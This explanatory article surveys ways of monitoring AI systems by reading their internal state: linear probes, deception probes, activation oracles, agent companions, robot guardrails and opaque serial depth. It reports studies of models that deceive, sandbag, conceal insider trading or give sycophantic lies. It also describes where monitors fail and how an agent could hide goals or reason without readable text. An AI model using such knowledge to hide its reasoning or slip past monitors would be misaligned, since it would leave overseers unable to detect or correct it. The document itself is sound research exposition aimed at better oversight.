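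The Bath participants also watched for only a few minutes, which is weak evidence about overseers who work with a robot for months. Those overseers might learn to read the display much better, or they might stop looking at it. With 20 to 30 people in each group, the experiments could detect a large gain in accuracy but could easily have missed smaller effects on trust or judgments about the robot's mind.

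The plans were about as easy to display as plans can be. A person wrote R5's plan by hand, and its six drives fit on one screen with names that science centre visitors could read, whereas a neural network's activations don't come with such names.

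## Experiments that read the internal state of neural networks

If the delivery robot's planner were Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model from Meta, an observer reading one layer would receive 8,192 numbers, called activations, for every token. "Heading for the dock" might correspond to a pattern across thousands of them, so the observer needs a decoder, a rule that turns activations into a statement about the planner. Researchers train most decoders on examples.

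### Training a linear probe

The simplest common decoder is the linear probe. To build one for "heading for the dock", a developer runs the planner on trips with known destinations and records the activations *h* from one layer. The developer labels each trip 1 if it went to the dock and 0 if it went anywhere else. The probe computes

*p* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* holds the probe's weights, *w* · *h* is the weighted sum of the activations, and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), turns any total *z* into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the robot is heading for the dock.

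Suppose the layer had only two activations, and training had produced *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −1. Activations of (2, 1) give a total of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and a probability of 0.73. Activations of (0.5, 1) give a total of −1.25 and a probability of 0.22.

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to bring the probabilities as close as possible to the labels. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

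The developer still has to choose a layer, usually by fitting a probe on each of several layers and comparing the probes' scores on trips kept out of the fitting. The best score may be partly due to luck, so the final score should come from a third set of trips. A plan also has many tokens, each with its own activations, and developers commonly average these to get a single *h*.

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study networks that classify images. Their formula is the same, but gives a probability for each of many classes. They blocked the gradient from the probes to the network. In ResNet-50, an already trained image network, a probe on the raw image got 99% of its predictions wrong. The error rate fell to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

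### What a good score shows

The falling error is puzzling at first because a layer can only pass on information that it received. The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, implies that the last layer of ResNet-50 can't contain more information about the image's class than the image itself does. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as rows of code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only in the photograph. A probe's score therefore measures how easily a simple rule can extract a property from a layer, and a low score doesn't show that the information is missing.

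A high probe score doesn't show that the network learned the property. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on layers with random, untrained weights brought the error down from 8% to 2%. The random layers happened to rearrange the image in a way that made the digits easier to separate.

A good score on new cases shows that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the label in cases like those tested. That may be enough for an alarm, provided it is used on similar cases. Claims about what the network represents or what causes its behaviour need further tests.

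### Control tasks

A probe has weights of its own, so it may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a real task and a control task. The real task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

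| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. This risk of memorisation is the main argument for keeping probes simple.

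Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there. A developer could run the same check on the delivery robot by giving every room number a random label. If the probe learns those labels too, its success at detecting trips to the dock might come from memorising room numbers.

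Control tasks can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real one. This gap, the probe's selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had ranked the probe as the best at reflecting the model. The control task's random labels depend on the word, and activations usually contain information about which word the model is processing. Activations can therefore contain the answers to the control task, and the paper traces the conflict to the assumption that they can't.

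Control tasks also fail to detect a probe that reads the wrong property. In one of the experiments in *Rift* (2026), a small language model gave honest answers and lies about 12 facts in each of three subjects (geography, science and history). A probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. However, all the lies came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. A control task with random labels would not reveal this, because the template is a real difference between the two sets of activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that high selectivity indicates that the network "genuinely encodes the target property", but that conclusion is too strong in a case like this.

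### A probe for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect conversations in which an AI's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write the training examples. Its early examples contained words that gave away whether the stakes were high, so they had it invent situations before writing messages about them in varied styles and languages. They also discarded examples that a simple word-counting program could classify from words such as "minor".

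The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Most of the experiments use a version slightly more complex than a linear probe. One set of weights scores each token for high stakes, and a second set determines how much each token counts towards the total.

McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical records, conversations about mental health and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, about as good as separate medium-sized language models. They needed roughly a millionth of the computation, because Llama computes the activations anyway. The result is encouraging because the probes had trained only on synthetic text.

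The test was easier than real use in that the researchers removed conversations GPT-4o labelled ambiguous. Because GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, the probes may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although people who labelled a sample mostly agreed with its labels.

With thresholds set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. If 100 conversations in 10,000 are high-stakes, the probe will catch 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that a probe should not act alone where false alarms affect users. They recommend using it as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a check that uses more compute.

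Some errors show what the probe was responding to. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona holiday plan. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved its performance.

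### Probes for deception

Reading internal state could add most when detecting deception, because the stakes of a conversation are usually visible in its text, but a good lie looks like an honest answer. This also makes examples of deception the hardest to get.

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed a way to train a deception probe without collecting real lies. They gave a model each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction had come first. It scored above 0.96 AUROC on more realistic cases, including models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a test (sandbagging). But it also flagged some completely honest answers as deceptive.

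In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, and tested it on ten deception datasets. They left the last five tokens of each statement out of the training data so that the probe couldn't simply learn whether the statement was true. They also trained probes with instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table gives AUROC for five of the datasets and the mean across all ten.

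| Dataset | General probe | Best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game, with explicit prompts to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie about known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

A score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, because the general probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example that suggests why, the model had instructions to act as a spokesperson protecting Boeing's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The general probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, the probe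 had learned to detect something closer to failing to do what the situation requires than to deception.

The specific probes look better partly because the researchers picked the best one for each dataset after seeing the results. When they chose a single probe in advance for all ten datasets, the mean rose only to 0.721. In a separate test on artificial examples of 16 kinds of deception, the probe meant for a given kind beat the general one in 12 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8.

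Probes trained on examples from the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Deceptive and honest answers therefore differ in Gemma's activations in ways a linear rule can detect. Finding the right rule is difficult without labelled examples of the kind of deception being tested.

### Lies unlike the training examples

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically how far such rules carry over. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others and also carried over to some of the earlier tests of strategic deception.

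They then tested the probes on two less similar kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note that the user had, for instance, a doctorate in mathematics and believed the answer was (A). The model's answer counted as a lie if it switched from its original answer to the user's. For the second dataset, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as a lie because it went against what the user expected. The probes scored about 0.55 on both, barely better than guessing.

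A probe trained on all the types together did well on each one. So a single direction in the activations, given by one set of probe weights, can separate truth from falsehood across very different cases, but training on one type doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has directions for truth at several levels of generality, from one that works for every type to others that work for a single type.

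Comparing a probe's weights with those of a probe trained on the new type predicted almost perfectly how well the first probe would carry over (*R*² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). The comparison emphasizes directions in which the activations vary a lot. It explains the failures well but is less useful for predicting them in advance, because training the second probe requires labelled examples of the new type.

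Further training can also make a model's lies harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B, which only continues text, but 0.62 in the version trained to act as an assistant. Developers therefore need to retest their probes after updating a model.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, also found that probes with standard training were fragile, this time in Google's Gemma 3 models. Probes trained on a wider range of writing styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 AUROC on styles absent from their training data. Kumar attributes the failures to narrow training data rather than a fundamental limit of probes. The result is strong evidence that probes can handle new styles, but weaker evidence that they can handle new reasons for lying, which are a larger change.

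### Does the network use what the probe found?

A probe can find a pattern that accompanies a behaviour without causing it, like the goal field that only fed a display. Researchers test for this by changing the pattern while the network runs and checking whether the network's output changes as expected.

Ying and colleagues did this with Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then shifted the activations at layer 15 along one truth direction at a time and measured the change in

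log *P*(correct answer) − log *P*(wrong answer)

The directions specific to one type of truth raised this quantity by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction, which works best for detection across all types, lowered it by 0.07, a relative drop of about 7%, so it did not make this model more truthful.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model says. The effects were small, and the questions tested only factual knowledge, which favoured directions learned from facts. The result matters less for a monitor, because a direction can reliably indicate a behaviour without causing it. But if the direction plays no part in producing the behaviour, further training could break the link between them.

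A read-only connection is enough to record activations, train a probe and run control tasks, but interventions require write access, usually to a copy of the network.

Interventions can also supply the labels for a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses patching, which inserts a hidden state recorded from a model's chain of thought into another run. Its probes predict from a state whether patching it will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state occurred. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they had detected something about the states beyond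 their position.

### Readers that answer in words

Each linear probe decodes one property, which someone has to choose in advance. An activation oracle is a language model that receives the planner's activations along with a question, so an observer of the delivery robot could input "Where is the planner trying to go?" without training a new decoder.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model they want to read. The oracle's prompt contains the question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each recorded activation vector, the list of numbers that a layer computed for one token. After the oracle's second layer, they add a recorded vector *v* to the oracle's own activations *h* at each placeholder:

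*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 50, the formula shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it, so recordings from different layers have a similar strength when they are added. The insertion changes only the oracle's state, and the link to the observed model stays read-only.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the observed model's instructions, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the third kind, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. For a model with eight billion parameters, training took ten hours on one high-end processor.

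Such a reader is difficult to test because it can use text inversion, which means reconstructing the text that the observed model was reading and answering from that text alone. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on information that was missing from the text. In one test, the observed models had been trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, models had learned invented facts about fictional people, and the oracle received activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. For the open models, it correctly identified details such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14% of the time, although the models themselves answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly.

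These results show that an oracle can read information that no one could get from the text, but most of its answers in these tests were wrong. Wrong answers are hard to recognise because they are as fluent as right ones. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when they have low confidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, looked for ways to catch the errors. The most effective was to ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the answers, and accept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. In a version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. The rule accepted an answer for only 19.4% of the items, but 94.3% of those answers were right. The rule can't catch errors the oracle makes consistently, such as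 a confusion it learned in training.

An oracle's answers can also be too vague to be useful. For example, "The model is thinking about how to solve the task" is nearly always true, so it is uninformative. Bauer and colleagues reduced vagueness with better training questions. They had a language model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but one that might be answerable from the activations at the split. An oracle trained on these questions gave more specific answers. It also made more false claims at first, because specific claims are easier to get wrong, but further changes to the training reduced them.

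Some of the oracles tended to answer "no" to any yes-or-no question. In a test on detecting sycophancy, one oracle got 50% right, no better than guessing. But the gap between its internal scores for "yes" and "no" still separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83, so the activations had supplied useful information that was mostly missing from the written answers.

Bauer and colleagues found that extra training on narrow tasks did not make their oracles better than simple linear probes. They recommend oracles for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, and note that reading the chain of thought often gives the same insight. They expect more from natural language autoencoders, which compress activations into a written description and learn by trying to rebuild the activations from it. A description that leaves out something important should make the reconstruction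 worse, so the training includes a check that oracles lack.

### What a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table in which each entry gives the rate at which one output changes when one internal value, or activation, changes slightly. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a short account of the research, the lens averages over many contexts the effects of activations on later outputs.

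If strengthening a pattern in the planner's activations raises the score of the word "dock" by 0.3 in two contexts and by 0 in a third, the average effect is 0.2. The pattern therefore generally makes the planner more likely to output "dock", even in a sentence where it outputs something else. A reader that uses this average effect needs no labelled examples of trips to the dock.

Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns the lens picks out the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain, which holds that a small part of processing becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. They tested the J-space for five properties of such a workspace, and *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* reports that it has all of them.

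The work has had some outside scrutiny from Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. Their *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) describes several rounds of exchanges with Lindsey, during which the research report changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method isn't confined to Claude. It also concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experience, though an observer connection doesn't depend on the answer.

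For oversight, the lens has an advantage over an oracle because its readings come from measured effects on the model's output, not from a second model's estimate. A reading can still be wrong, since it relies on an average over many contexts that may not apply to the current one. A developer could test a reading by weakening the "dock" pattern in a copy of the planner and checking whether the planner becomes less likely to mention the dock.

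The lens is also designed to detect only content that the model could put into words. If the workspace comparison is right, most processing happens outside the J-space. The lens would not detect a habit that sends the robot to the dock without ever becoming reportable.

### Can internal reading become a dependable check?

Researchers who expect internal reading to become dependable can point out that when probes fail, training them on broader data usually fixes them. Kumar found this for new styles, and Ying and colleagues found it for new types of lie. In both cases, the activations already contained the relevant information. Oracles are a recent invention, and they also improve with more varied training.

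The opposing view is that a decoder detects whatever its training examples have in common, which may not be what its developers intended. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also worked on the deception probe of February 2025.

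One classification of deception, borrowed from the study of animals, separates three kinds. A stick insect's body deceives predators without any action by the insect. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, and only her deception is strategic. A language model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Many datasets also use prompts that tell the model to play a deceptive character, and a model that does so may only be following instructions. In other cases, the prompt seems to change what the model believes, so a supposed lie is an honest mistake.

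If the labels are wrong in these ways, a detector could score 0.99 and still miss the behaviour that worries people most. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might carry over to strategic ones, as has often happened in machine learning, but they object that nobody can check this without examples of strategic deception. Most of the problem would remain even if the detector questioned the model instead of reading its activations.

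Both sides accept that probes work well on behaviour for which developers have good labelled examples. They disagree about whether broad training will also catch a kind of deception that nobody has labelled, and the evidence so far favours those who doubt it. The probe that worked on all of Ying and colleagues' datasets was trained on examples of each. Probes trained without examples of sycophantic lies missed most of them, although sycophancy is common and well known. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors. Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to decide which kind of deception they fear and build a probe for it.

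A fairer test of the hopeful view would train a probe on many kinds of deception, test it on one kind left out of training, and repeat this with each kind left out in turn. Good scores on the omitted kinds would be evidence that broad training helps a probe detect unexpected kinds of deception. The omitted kinds would still be ones that researchers know how to produce and label. Engineers can send the delivery robot to the charging dock a thousand times to test a probe for that destination, but they have no comparable set of trips on which they know the planner was trying to deceive them.

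## Observer components inside language model agents

Examples of an agent repeating itself are much easier to collect than examples of an agent deceiving someone. *The cognitive companion*, published in April 2026, uses examples of repetition to build an observer, called the companion, that runs alongside a language model agent. The companion tries to detect when the agent is repeating itself, drifting from its task or stuck, and then gives it advice. Most software for building agents handles these problems with simple rules. LangGraph, for example, stops an agent after 25 steps by default, even if it is still making progress.

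### Two companions for one agent

The agent is Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google. It works on each task in six written steps. The researchers built two companions that check the agent after every second step.

One companion is a separate call to the same model, with the text of the agent's last three steps in the prompt. The model must pick a status (looping, drifting, stuck or on track), give a one-sentence reason and write guidance if the agent needs any. These calls took about 11% of the total running time.

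The other companion reads hidden states. It takes the 2,560 activations at layer 28 of 42 and averages each over the last ten tokens. A linear probe, of the kind described in the previous section, turns these averages into a probability that the agent is "degraded", which covers looping, drifting and being stuck. If the probability exceeds 0.55, the companion intervenes. The researchers measured the running time and found no increase.

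In all the experiments, the companions intervened by inserting guidance into the agent's context. The companion has an observer connection to layer 28 and a control connection to the agent's input, and the experiments tested the two together. No experiment gave an agent similar guidance on a fixed schedule without reading its state, so it is hard to tell whether an improvement comes from detecting trouble at the right moment or just from the reminder.

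The text-reading companion judged every step, and its judgments supplied the labels for training the probe. The best set of training data had 35 examples, 25 on track and 10 degraded. The researchers trained a probe on each of four layers and tested it by cross-validation, which holds back a different part of the examples each time. Layer 28 did best, with an AUROC of 0.840, and the others scored between 0.72 and 0.78. The AUROC is based on only 250 pairs of one degraded and one on-track example, so a different score for one or two examples could change it noticeably. Choosing the best of four layers probably inflates the result too.

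These labels also limit what the probe's results can show. The probe was trained to reproduce another monitor's judgments of the text, so a perfect score would mean that it matches those judgments with less computation. To find out whether the activations reveal trouble that the text does not, the researchers would need labels from another source, such as people who read the whole run and mark where it went wrong.

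### Results on six tasks

The main experiment compared the agent alone with the agent plus either companion, on six tasks with three runs per condition. Gemma itself scored every step from 0 to 10 for relevance, progress and coherence. The table shows the effect on these scores as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. Positive numbers favour the companion.

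| Task | Expected problem | Companion that reads text | Companion that reads hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | Looping | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | Looping | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Nature of consciousness | Drifting | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Designing a startup | Drifting | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Choosing a database | Little, the task has a clear end | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Designing an algorithm | Little, the task has a clear end | +0.77 | +0.73 |
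| Mean | | +0.047 | +0.471 |

The companion that reads hidden states has a mean of +0.471, but this falls to about +0.16 without the liar paradox task. The paper reports no significance tests, but a simple one across the six tasks gives a *p* of about 0.3, so chance could easily explain the result.

The individual values are also fragile, because each condition has three runs. If five of the six runs get the same score and one run with a companion scores lower, *d* is −0.82, however small the difference. The value −0.82 appears three times in the table, so a single slightly worse run could have caused each apparent harm.

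The AUROC of 0.840 does not apply to the probe that produced these effects. For the six-task experiment, the researchers collected new training data in which only three of the 32 examples were degraded, too few to calculate a cross-validated AUROC. The training tasks also came from the same set as the test tasks, which makes success easier than it would be on new tasks.

The text-reading companion's best-known result, a 52 to 62% reduction in repetition, comes from two early sessions on the liar paradox. The researchers measured repetition as the share of distinct words in two consecutive steps that appear in both. In one comparison, this share fell from 0.367 to 0.176. Across the six tasks of the later experiment, the text-reading companion had almost no average effect on repetition (*d* = 0.014), while the companion that reads hidden states reduced it (*d* = −0.646).

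According to the paper, companions have neutral or negative effects on structured tasks, which have a clear end, so developers should switch them off for those tasks. The paper's averages for these tasks are −0.29 with the text-reading companion and 0.00 with the other. However, the results for the two tasks average about −0.03 and +0.37 respectively, because both companions helped with the algorithm. The data barely support the advice, though it is a sensible precaution because interrupting an agent that is working well can only do harm.

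The researchers also tried the text-reading companion on two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The companion intervened about once per run, and measured quality did not change on any of three tasks. The paper suggests that models of this size may be unable to act on the guidance. Alternatively, the measure may have missed a change, because for these models it relied mainly on answer length and simple signs of completeness.

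In several runs the companion never intervened, yet the agent's work seemed as good as it was without the companion, or better. The researchers tentatively call this a "presence effect" and say it could come from biased scoring, random variation or some influence from starting up the companion. A silent companion should leave the run unchanged, so any real difference would mean that something other than its interventions was affecting the agent. Running the agent twice with the same random draws, once with a silent companion and once without, would show whether there is a real difference.

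The researchers call their work a feasibility study. It shows that a component can read another's activations during a multi-step task and trigger an intervention while adding almost no time. It is still unclear whether this makes agents better at their work.

### Plans and commands

An observer can also work without reading activations. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that reads the regions a robot is attending to, its candidate plans and paths, and its motor commands. The monitor relies on latent embeddings, the lists of numbers inside the robot's model, only if someone has deliberately exposed them.

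Two gates act on the monitor's output, and the robot can't move unless both allow it. A decision gate can reject a plan and request a new one or prompt the user for clarification. An action gate can change or stop commands on their way to the motors.

Kim and colleagues choose explicit plans partly to keep the monitor from sharing the model's mistakes. If the delivery robot's model mistakes a glass door for an open corridor, its activations will probably encode an open corridor, so an observer that reads them may repeat the mistake. An observer with its own distance sensor can detect that the planned path runs into the door. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues want the monitor to share no parameters or training objectives with the model. They concede that this independence is hard to achieve if the monitor is also a large model, since both may have been trained on the same data.

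An observer at the decision gate also sees the plan the robot is about to carry out, whereas a goal field may only feed a display while the motors follow something else. The observer therefore doesn't have to work out which internal state causes the movement. But it doesn't learn the reason for the plan. "Take the stairs" reads the same whether the lift is slow or the planner is avoiding a camera in it.

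In one hypothetical example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot while it still held the pan. Instead, the monitor defines a keep-out area around the child, with a clearance of 1.0 m, compared with 0.3 m if collision were the only danger. The action gate then slows the robot and steers it around the area. This works because the monitor and the gate interpret positions and distances the same way, whereas activations would need a decoder first. The paper argues for the design but doesn't test it.

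### Modules that share only text

*A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a working agent whose modules communicate in text. It runs ALTER3, a humanoid robot with more than 20 modules. Some modules describe camera images or predict what will happen next, and three produce an inner dialogue. Each module's internal state is private, and the modules coordinate by sending messages and storing text in a shared memory.

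Many of the modules call language models run by outside companies, so an observer can't read their activations and has to rely on text. One advantage of text is that people can trace an idea through it. For example, an entry in the robot's memory mentions that Magi B, one of the inner-dialogue modules, suggested juggling flaming torches. Magi B's output contains both the suggestion and the reason it gave, that people love danger. A probe trained to detect looping would reveal neither. However, another module deletes memories it classifies as unnecessary, so an observer has to keep its own copy to have a full history.

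Maruyama and colleagues present their agent as a practical version of Minsky's theory. One of its modules, the Meta System Report, monitors the others. It receives 30 memories, a prompt, an image and data on the computer's load, and writes a report on the state of the whole system. The Prompt Modifier module uses these reports to rewrite the instructions of important modules, and several modules use them to decide whether to run. Together these parts resemble Minsky's B-brain.

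Observation and control are in separate modules, unlike in the B-brain. An engineer could switch off the Prompt Modifier, stop the other modules from reading the reports, and still keep the reports for people to read. ALTER3 ran for about 14 hours in a public space at the 2025 Architecture Biennale in Venice and talked with visitors. Maruyama and colleagues say its modules stayed coherent throughout, but they report no measure of coherence and no comparison with an agent without the monitoring module.

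A forum post, *Aligned AI via monitoring objectives in AutoGPT-like systems*, makes a general case for reading the text passed between modules. AutoGPT was an early program that chained many calls to a language model to complete a larger task. To pursue a goal over many calls, such a system has to pass information about the goal from one call to the next. An overseer who reads every channel therefore has a chance of finding a harmful goal and shutting the system down.

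The post describes two ways this could fail. If developers train the whole system to perform better, the calls may learn to exchange compressed text that people can't read. A call could also hide its goal on purpose. According to the post, this would be difficult to keep up, because the call would have to write a prompt that passes the goal on to the next call without alarming the overseer.

The argument depends on the assumption that a single call cannot pursue a goal by itself. That assumption becomes less safe as models do more work within each call. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. A goal that a model forms and acts on within one call may never appear in a channel between modules.

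Reading an agent's text works better than reading its activations when the text determines the agent's next step and training has not made it misleading. An observer that reads activations can detect a property that does not appear in the text, but it needs access to the model and labelled examples of that property. Because the two kinds of observer can fail for different reasons, an agent's designers may well want both.

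### How much can happen between two readable points

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to measure how much hidden reasoning a model's design allows. They treat the model's computation as a network of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. People can read some points in this network, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a readable point.

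Operations that run side by side add no depth. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then the two results. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two layers of four units and one output:

- In the first layer, every unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps.
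- In the second layer, every unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which takes 4 steps.
- The output multiplies four numbers (1 step) and adds them (2 steps), which takes 3 steps.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Gemma 3 1B, a much larger network, the depth is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. This is 4,490 at the model's maximum length, and doubling the text would add only 8 steps. The depth of Gemma 3 27B reaches 11,662. These figures are upper bounds, since a shallower network might compute the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates the depth in seconds, with results about 28% higher than those calculated by hand.

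*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applies the measure to systems with several parts. The table combines results from both papers.

| Design | Longest path without readable text |
|---|---|
| One model that reasons in text | One pass through the model |
| Several agents or modules that exchange only text | One pass through the deepest model |
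| One model that feeds its activations back to itself instead of text | One pass, multiplied by the number of rounds |
| Several agents that exchange activations | The longest chain of exchanges |
| A model that stores activations in a lasting memory and reads them later | No limit that follows from the size of the model |

A model as deep as Gemma 3 1B could reach a depth of about 4.5 million if it fed its activations back for 1,000 rounds. A system like ALTER3's, however, can run for 14 hours without getting any deeper if each of its models reasons in text, because its modules pass only text to each other.

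The result depends on what counts as readable, which Sheffield and colleagues define more specifically than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do. The model must have learned to produce the tokens from material that people understand, such as text or computer code. Developers must not have added new kinds of output, such as activations, or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for another kind of data. Sheffield and colleagues call the result NLS depth. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, *d* activations per token and *S* tokens of context, it is roughly

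*L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token, so with a context of 131,072 tokens its depth is about 80 · (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a chain of thought above 17,000.

A company can calculate NLS depth before it trains a model, which helps it choose a design. However, the measure ignores most of what happens in training. A chain of thought that becomes garbled still counts as readable, and the depth stays the same when a model learns to do several steps of reasoning in a single pass and writes less down. NLS depth therefore limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, but it doesn't measure how much of a given model's reasoning is hidden.

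The calculation can also overstate depth. Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high value to a flaw in their definition, which counts the model's long chains of operations even though they do very little work. Both papers calculate depth, but neither tests whether monitors miss more in deeper models, so the link between depth and monitoring is still mainly theoretical.

Some designs are hard to classify, such as Google's DiffusionGemma, which produces many tokens at once and revises them in rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates bounds on the model's depth and concludes that it keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, but that different training could make the hidden states of future models much more opaque.

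### Reporting the depth

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to publish the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and to have outsiders verify it. Interviews with employees and a way for employees to report false claims could be enough to verify the depth without showing outsiders the design. Companies could state the depth as a multiple of an open model's depth so that readers can interpret it.

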